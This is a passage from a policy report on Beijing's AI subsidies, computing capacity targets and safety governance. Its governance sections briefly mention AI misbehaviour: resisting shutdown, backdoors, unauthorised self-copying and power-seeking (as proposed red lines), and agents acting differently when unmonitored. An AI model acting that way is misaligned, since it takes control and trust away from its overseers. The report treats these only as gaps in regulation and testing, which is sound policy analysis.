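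| Compute, 2025 | The bureau | Companies and research institutes spending at least 80 million yuan, or 20 million for general-purpose agents | Up to 20%, at most 30 million yuan |
| Compute, 2026 | The bureau | Research institutes | Up to 50%, at most 30 million yuan |
| | | Industrial and software projects with contracts of at least 20 million yuan | Up to 20%, at most 5 million yuan |
| | | Open-source projects | Up to 20%, at most 1 million yuan |
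| | | Newly filed models | Up to 10%, at most 300,000 yuan |
| Model, 2024 | The bureau | Companies, schools and hospitals using another firm's filed model | Up to 50% for online use or 20% for a private installation, falling as the bill rises; at most 5 million yuan a year |
| Yizhuang compute, 2026 | The zone | Organisations operating there | Up to 30% of GPU rental, at most 20 million yuan a year |
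| Yizhuang model, 2026 | The zone | Organisations operating there and using a filed model | Up to 50%, at most 5 million yuan a year |

The bureau's rules for 2025 and 2026 limit total public support to half the approved cost of a computing contract. A company in Yizhuang could in principle reach that limit by taking 30% from the zone and 20% from the bureau.

Under most of these schemes, the customer pays first, collects contracts, invoices and usage records, and waits for officials to review them, which is awkward for a start-up with little cash. On 14 July 2026 Yizhuang launched a platform that deducts the model subsidy at the moment of use, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). Any company operating legally in the zone can buy access to models through a single JD Cloud service. The subsidy can reach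 65%, on top of a group discount, and the system automatically checks the company's credit and other records. Yizhuang has said it will speed up compute vouchers too.

Beijing spent over 700 million yuan on computing subsidies for nearly 100 companies between 2023 and January 2026, according to figures from bureau official Zhang Jinrui reported by China Daily. That averages about 7 million yuan per company. Zhang said the subsidies cut the companies' computing costs by more than 15%, which implies that they spent roughly 4.7 billion yuan on computing in total. Beijing's subsidies are not unusually generous by Chinese standards. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission offered 600 million yuan of compute vouchers in one set of measures in July 2025, with refunds of up to 30% from the city and, with district help, up to 100% of rent for up to a year.

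### Public computing platforms

Vouchers make existing capacity cheaper, while the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform is meant to provide a large new cluster. Construction began on 15 September 2023, and a first cluster of 3,500 petaflops opened in March 2024. By March 2025 the platform had passed 10,000 petaflops, making it the largest single cluster in Beijing, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). That is the size of the two clusters the Computing Plan prioritized.

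The platform is for training and running models with trillions of parameters. With so many chips working on one job, a single broken part can stop a training run that has lasted for weeks. The operators use a monitoring system to predict hardware failures and repair faults, and they expect to complete more than 99% of training tasks over a year.

The Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center, an exaflop-scale centre in Chaoyang that 北电数智 described in its case study, was finished at about the same time. The building also has space for start-ups and for companies to share data under controlled conditions, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025). The platform the bureau planned for connecting computing centres now exists too. It is one of the places where open-source developers can publish a project to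 get a voucher in 2026.

### From 60 exaflops to 200

Beijing had 60,000 petaflops of computing power at the end of 2025, a third more than the Computing Plan's target of 45,000. The Beijing Municipal Government reported in March 2026 that the city had added 38,000 petaflops during 2025, so it must have started that year with about 22,000. In January 2026 Zhang announced a target of about 200,000 petaflops by 2027.

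| | Petaflops | Change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 (implied) | 22,000 | |
| End of 2025 (reported) | 60,000 | +38,000 in one year |
| 2027 (target) | 200,000 | +140,000 in two years |

To reach the target by the end of 2027, the total has to grow by 70,000 petaflops a year, nearly twice as much as in 2025. The growth rate would be lower, at about 83% a year compared with more than 170% in 2025. But the absolute increase is the better guide to how hard this will be, because each addition needs chips, buildings and electricity.

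Part of the increase may be outside Beijing. Zhang tied the target to a cross-regional supply system with large clusters in Hebei and Tianjin and "corridors" to Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai. CGTN's *Beijing targets 200,000 petaflops of computing capacity by 2027* (2026) reports that the government is encouraging internet and telecoms companies to build capacity. If the 2027 total includes clusters elsewhere and the 2025 total doesn't, Beijing could reach 200 exaflops without tripling the capacity inside its borders.

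Computing targets can be defined broadly. The Chongqing Municipal Government's consultation draft, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, sets a target of 110,000 petaflops by 2027 for the capacity that the city's hub can *dispatch*. The plan relies partly on bringing in computing from Xinjiang, in the far west.

Numerical precision matters at least as much. Computers can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits, and an AI chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second when the numbers are half as long. The same cluster might therefore count as 10 exaflops at 16 bits and 20 at 8 bits. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* avoids the problem by setting separate targets: 14 exaflops at 32 bits for general computing, 25 at 16 bits for AI, and 2 at 64 bits for supercomputers. Beijing does not state the precision of its headline figures.

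A total also adds up the chips' maximum speeds rather than the work they do. Two clusters with the same number of petaflops can train models at very different speeds if one has less memory, slower connections or poorer software, which is often a problem with newer Chinese chips. Some capacity may also be unused. Zhang put Beijing's overall utilisation above 85%, but this could mean either that customers have rented that share of the machines or that the machines are busy that share of the time. The academy found that use of AI computing centres varied widely across China, and that centres led by local governments or state investors had particular room for improvement. Beijing may well do better than most because it has so many developers nearby.

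### The "Galaxy" corridor

The city's digital-economy plan for 2026 to 2030 combines the regional clusters into a single project, the "Galaxy computing corridor" (银河算廊). It would run from Yanqing and Changping in northern Beijing, through Wuqing in Tianjin and Zhangjiakou and Langfang in Hebei, to sites in Inner Mongolia and Shanxi. A dispatch centre would send each computing job to a suitable cluster.

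The city wants a maximum network delay of 1 millisecond within Beijing, 3 milliseconds in the surrounding area and 5 milliseconds to the west. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a 5-millisecond limit allows at most 1,000 km if it applies one way, or 500 km if it applies to the round trip. Inner Mongolia's nearer data centres are close enough to meet that limit, but Qinghai, which Zhang mentioned in January, is too far. Delay matters little, though, for a training run that takes weeks inside one cluster.

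Electricity is the main reason to build data centres in the west. In its 2024 measures on green computing, Inner Mongolia's government promises data centres in the Horinger cluster stable, low electricity prices and at least 80% renewable power. It also offers renewable-energy quotas to AI computing projects of more than 10,000 petaflops that cost at least 10 billion yuan. Beijing's plan requires all new AI computing centres to run entirely on renewable electricity, which is much easier to do near wind farms than in the city's Haidian district.

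The city also wants to improve its ability to build clusters of 100,000 chips, about ten times the size the academy considers necessary for training a foundation model. Like the 2027 target, this is a goal for what Beijing can build. The city wants to use the region's computing network to test Chinese hardware sooner, but it has set no date by which most of the corridor's chips must be Chinese.

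## Safety and governance provisions, and who enforces them

The rules that can keep a chatbot off the market in Beijing are national, and the cyberspace authorities enforce them. In its own policies, the city mostly offers companies help complying with those rules, funds research and lists things it wants to build. The bureau has a small part in this.

### The clauses of 2023

Five of the 21 steps in the 2023 Measures concern safety. In the Beijing Municipal Government's English summary, each describes something the city will do, and none carries a penalty. The steps guide city departments but do not bind companies.

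In step 9, the city promised open platforms for testing large models. According to Heide, it wanted independent non-profit organisations to write the tests, a detail missing from the English summary. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched one such platform, FlagEval, in June 2023. Work on evaluation was still unfinished in September 2026, when the city's digital-economy plan again called for a graded system of model evaluation. In draft measures, Zhongguancun Science City has also proposed supporting a national platform for testing models and another for safety and ethics.

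Step 18 was a trial of "inclusive and prudent supervision" (包容审慎监管), a policy of giving new technologies room to develop while watching for risks, planned for the main areas of Zhongguancun. Within two months, the central government had included the same policy in Article 3 of its interim rules on generative AI, so a local trial had less to add. No separate rules for Zhongguancun are known to have resulted.

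Step 20 covers network security and personal data. The city said it would clarify who is responsible for what. But companies already had duties under national laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so this step probably changed little.

The 2023 Plan includes a research task on "trustworthy AI". In the science commission's draft, the task covers the stability, explainability, fairness and security of AI systems, cryptography for private data, and a scheme for grading how trustworthy a model is. It sets subjects for researchers and does not bind companies. Explainability is also on the 2026 list, which could mean that progress has been slow or that planners carry headings over from earlier plans.

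### Did the city want research on alignment?

Heide also found that the city seemed keen on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), or getting a model to do what people mean it to do, and noted that this is a central part of safety research at some leading AI companies. The phrase is in the Chinese text of the Measures, but step 7, on algorithms, lists it with cognitive reasoning and instruction learning as a method for tuning a model. The English summary mentions cognitive reasoning but omits intent alignment.

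Heide was right that the city wanted this work, but the context suggests a commercial motive at least as much as a safety one, since a model that misunderstands its users is a poor product. The draft of the Plan uses the word "alignment" (对齐) only for matching different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. The 2026 digital-economy plan lists "understanding intent" next to writing code as an ability to improve.

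### How a chatbot gets permission

For a public chatbot, filing works much like a licence. Article 17 of the national rules, in force since 15 August 2023, requires providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The authorities have applied this to general chatbots.

A company applies to the cyberspace office of the province or city where it is registered. The application then goes to the national Cyberspace Administration of China, which makes the final decision. Ernie Bot, made by the Haidian-based company Baidu, was one of the first chatbots to go through this process. Baidu opened it to invited users in March 2023, before China's generative AI rules existed, and to everyone on 31 August, sixteen days after the rules took effect.

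Step 19 of the Measures and task 15 of the Plan set out the city's role. Officials keep in regular contact with developers, guide them through the assessment and encourage them to set up their own safeguards. They can tell a start-up that its test records are insufficient, for example, but they can't approve the service.

After a service launches, its provider must explain to inspectors where the training data came from, how much there is, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. If the provider finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

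Article 16 lists industry and information technology departments among the many that supervise generative AI "within their own responsibilities". This gives the bureau a general role, but Article 17 does not name it as part of the filing process.

The largest enforcement figures are national. According to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, the Cyberspace Administration reported in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The bulletin's summary has no separate figure for Beijing.

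Beijing had 183 registered large models, according to the science commission's white paper of November 2025, as reported in Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). That total counts only successful filings. Judging how strict the check is would also require knowing how many applications failed or how many changes the authorities demanded.

### What the checks test

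The most detailed guide to the checks is a national standard in force since November 2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates. The standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, so developers have good reason to follow it. Baidu and DeepSeek were among the many organisations that helped write it.

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not use the source. It checks another sample after collection, then filters all the data before training.

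The provider also tests the model's answers, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all the others, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the state
- discrimination
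- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- harm to other people's rights, including privacy
- answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised uses, such as medicine

None of these groups covers what a very capable model could do. A provider doesn't have to measure whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it would resist being shut down. Some tests could touch on these subjects by accident, since a question about making a bomb also concerns violent content. The standard's requirement to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) is more relevant, but it deals with tampering more than with a model that develops aims of its own.

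CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new versions.

Article 2 of the national rules also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Beijing company could therefore train a much stronger model and use it internally to write code or run experiments without filing it. The exemption makes sense for risks to public opinion, because the public never sees the output, but it makes much less sense for loss of control, since a company's internal systems are one of the places where a badly behaved agent could do damage.

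### Ethics review

In step 21 of the Measures, the city promised a public platform for research ethics, with training for reviewers. In task 16 of the Plan, the science commission went further and wanted to "explore" having outside experts re-examine the results of research organisations' own ethics reviews for high-risk AI research.

The central government soon made that second check compulsory for some work. Its trial measures on science ethics review, in force since December 2023, require expert re-review for a short list of activities, including the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks and of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Unlike filing, this review covers research before release, although ethics committees may be poorly equipped to judge what an advanced model can do.

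The science commission later published a draft on ethics governance to carry out the national measures in Beijing. It puts the main responsibility on universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies, and calls for coordination among the departments that oversee each sector.

The 2026 national rules on AI ethics review may give the bureau a duty, but no specific duty has been proven. The rules would not name a city bureau, so any duty would fall to it as Beijing's industry department. Such a duty is plausible because the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the draft rules. But the city's digital-economy plan calls for stronger AI ethics review without assigning it to any department, and the science commission has done the visible work on ethics so far.

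### The two research institutes

The city helped create the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2018 and has supported it since. The draft of the 2023 Plan promises research bodies of this kind continued support for work on general agents and scientific computing, in a clause that doesn't mention safety. It also lists a "BAAI Scholars" scheme among the city's programmes for attracting researchers.

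BAAI has nevertheless done some safety work. Besides running FlagEval, it hosted a meeting in March 2024 at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. These included systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power or help make weapons of mass destruction. The filing standard leaves out risks of this kind.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is newer and more specialised. It started in 2024 with the city's backing, under Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It studies the safety of advanced models, ethics and governance. Neither institute is a regulator, so if one found a dangerous ability in a Beijing company's model, it could publish the result or warn officials but could not stop the release.

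### The commitments of September 2026

The city went further in two plans in September 2026. In the digital-economy plan, it committed to an AI attack-and-defence laboratory and a "range" (靶场) for testing models, a closed environment where specialists attack a system to find its weak points. The city also wants to monitor the risks of moving to AI and prepare for emergencies, including model failures and computing outages.

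The municipal government's other plan, for a "digital and intelligent Beijing" (数智北京), also includes the testing range and adds a toolkit for attacks and tests. It calls for a system for supervising AI content and tighter security management of agents. Under the plan, the city will also continue to review, assess and inspect large models used in government. This is perhaps the firmest commitment, because the city can give orders to its own departments without a new law.

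The range and the laboratory could be used to look for dangerous capabilities, but the wording points mainly to ordinary security, such as finding vulnerabilities and defending against attackers, and the digital-economy plan calls for AI products that detect threats. The plan doesn't name an operator for the range, and whether anyone tests how an agent behaves when it has no sign of being monitored will depend on who runs it.

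The digital-economy plan also promises to protect people's right to know about algorithmic decisions and to appeal them. Under the national Personal Information Protection Law, people in China can already ask for an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and can refuse a decision made only by a machine. A right to appeal would be a useful addition, but creating one that residents could use in court would require legislation, not just a plan.

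None of the plan's twelve headline indicators measures AI safety, and the only binding one is the energy efficiency of data centres. An official who neglects the testing range is therefore less likely to attract notice than one who misses the economic growth target.

Beijing's new rules on professional titles allow AI engineers to qualify in safety governance, one of four specialisms. This specialism includes testing AI systems and reviewing their ethics.

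### The missing AI regulation

In January 2026 the municipal legislature put an AI industry regulation on its list of 36 topics for the year, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2026, Beijing plans to enact regulations* (2026). The list also included a regulation on the private economy, and the two have fared very differently.

The city presented the private economy draft to the legislature's standing committee on 29 July. The committee heard a report on revisions on 10 September and took up the draft again on 26 November. It passed the regulation the next day, as 北京日报's *《北京市民营经济促进条例》明年1月1日起实施* (2026) reports. The agendas Qianlong published for those three meetings list no AI regulation. In its September plan, the city still promised to "advance" local AI legislation. If an AI draft takes as long as the private economy one did, it can't pass before 2027.

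Other places are ahead of Beijing in drafting local AI laws. In an October 2026 review, Outlook Weekly (瞭望), a state news magazine, listed drafts under way in Guangdong and Jiangsu provinces and in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen and Guangzhou. It did not list Beijing.

Shanghai and Shenzhen have had AI regulations since 2022, and both classify uses of AI by risk. High-risk uses need an assessment in advance and a system of warnings. For other uses, companies disclose information beforehand and the authorities intervene afterwards if something goes wrong. These laws came before ChatGPT, and a legal scholar told Outlook Weekly that their main purpose was to help the industry get established. The problem the magazine reports from the Shenzhen legislature's inspection of how its law was working also concerned promotion, as officials were better at announcing uses for AI than at getting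 them adopted.

The newer drafts are more specific. Jiangsu's would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions on request in fields such as healthcare, finance and justice. Hangzhou's would require officials to keep records when an algorithm helps them make a public decision. These duties are close to what the city promised in September, but unlike those promises, a court could apply them once they became law.

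### Why cars have a law

Beijing's legislature passed binding regulations on autonomous vehicles on 31 December 2024, and they took effect on 1 April 2025. A company must put its vehicles through road tests and demonstration runs before it can apply for a pilot service on public roads. The bureau, the traffic police and the transport authorities each have duties under the regulations, so the bureau has a role in safety in this area of AI.

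The city already had years of experience, because companies had been testing vehicles in the driving zone centred on Yizhuang since before the 2023 Plan. In that plan, the science commission wanted to extend the zone to a third stage. Smart roads and connected vehicles covered 600 square kilometres of Beijing in 2025, and the city wants them to cover all 2,260 square kilometres inside the Sixth Ring Road by 2030.

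| Instrument | Issued by | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Measures | The city's General Office | Offers help; no penalties |
| National generative AI rules, 2023 | The Cyberspace Administration and six other national bodies | Assessment and filing for some public services; penalties up to suspension |
| Autonomous vehicle regulations, 2024 | The city's legislature | Tests in stages before a pilot service |
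| Shanghai and Shenzhen AI regulations, 2022 | The two cities' legislatures | Advance assessment of high-risk uses, disclosure for others |
| Beijing AI regulation | Planned for the city's legislature | None yet |

Self-driving cars are easier for a city to regulate than a chatbot made in Haidian, which has users all over China on the day it launches. The roads and the traffic police are local, crashes are visible, and the city can require a company to prove itself on one set of streets before it moves to the next.

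### Light rules or a conflict of interest?

That difference is a good argument for leaving most of the rules to the central government. A strict city law would cover only part of the market, and a software company can move to another city more easily than a car factory can. The experts Outlook Weekly interviewed thought that questions such as legal liability and citizens' rights need national legislation. In November 2026, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission said the central government was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, 北京日报 reported, so the city might soon have to rewrite any law it passed now.

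The technology also changes quickly, and a detailed law written for the chatbots of 2023 would have barely covered agents. Dong Yulan, who is responsible for AI at Hangzhou's development and reform commission, defends rules that base the level of supervision on use and risk and leave room to adjust it.

The counterargument is that the city has an interest in seeing its companies pass, because an official who coaches a company through its security assessment may work for a government that will later count the result as an achievement. The mayor, Yin Yong, told the legislature in January 2026 that Beijing consistently had the most registered models in the country. Under the sub-centre's draft measures, rewards for new filings would also cover "deep synthesis" algorithms, used in tools such as face-swapping, as long as the product is in successful use.

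This conflict is probably tolerable for content, because the Cyberspace Administration makes the decision and has its own strong reasons to care about what chatbots tell people. Paying for compliance can even be sensible if it persuades a small company to do the tests properly.

The conflict is more serious for the risks that filing doesn't cover. No authority has to approve a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use, so any early warning would have to come from the company, an ethics committee it set up, or a laboratory the city pays for. The city departments that would receive the warning are also trying to build a trillion-yuan industry.
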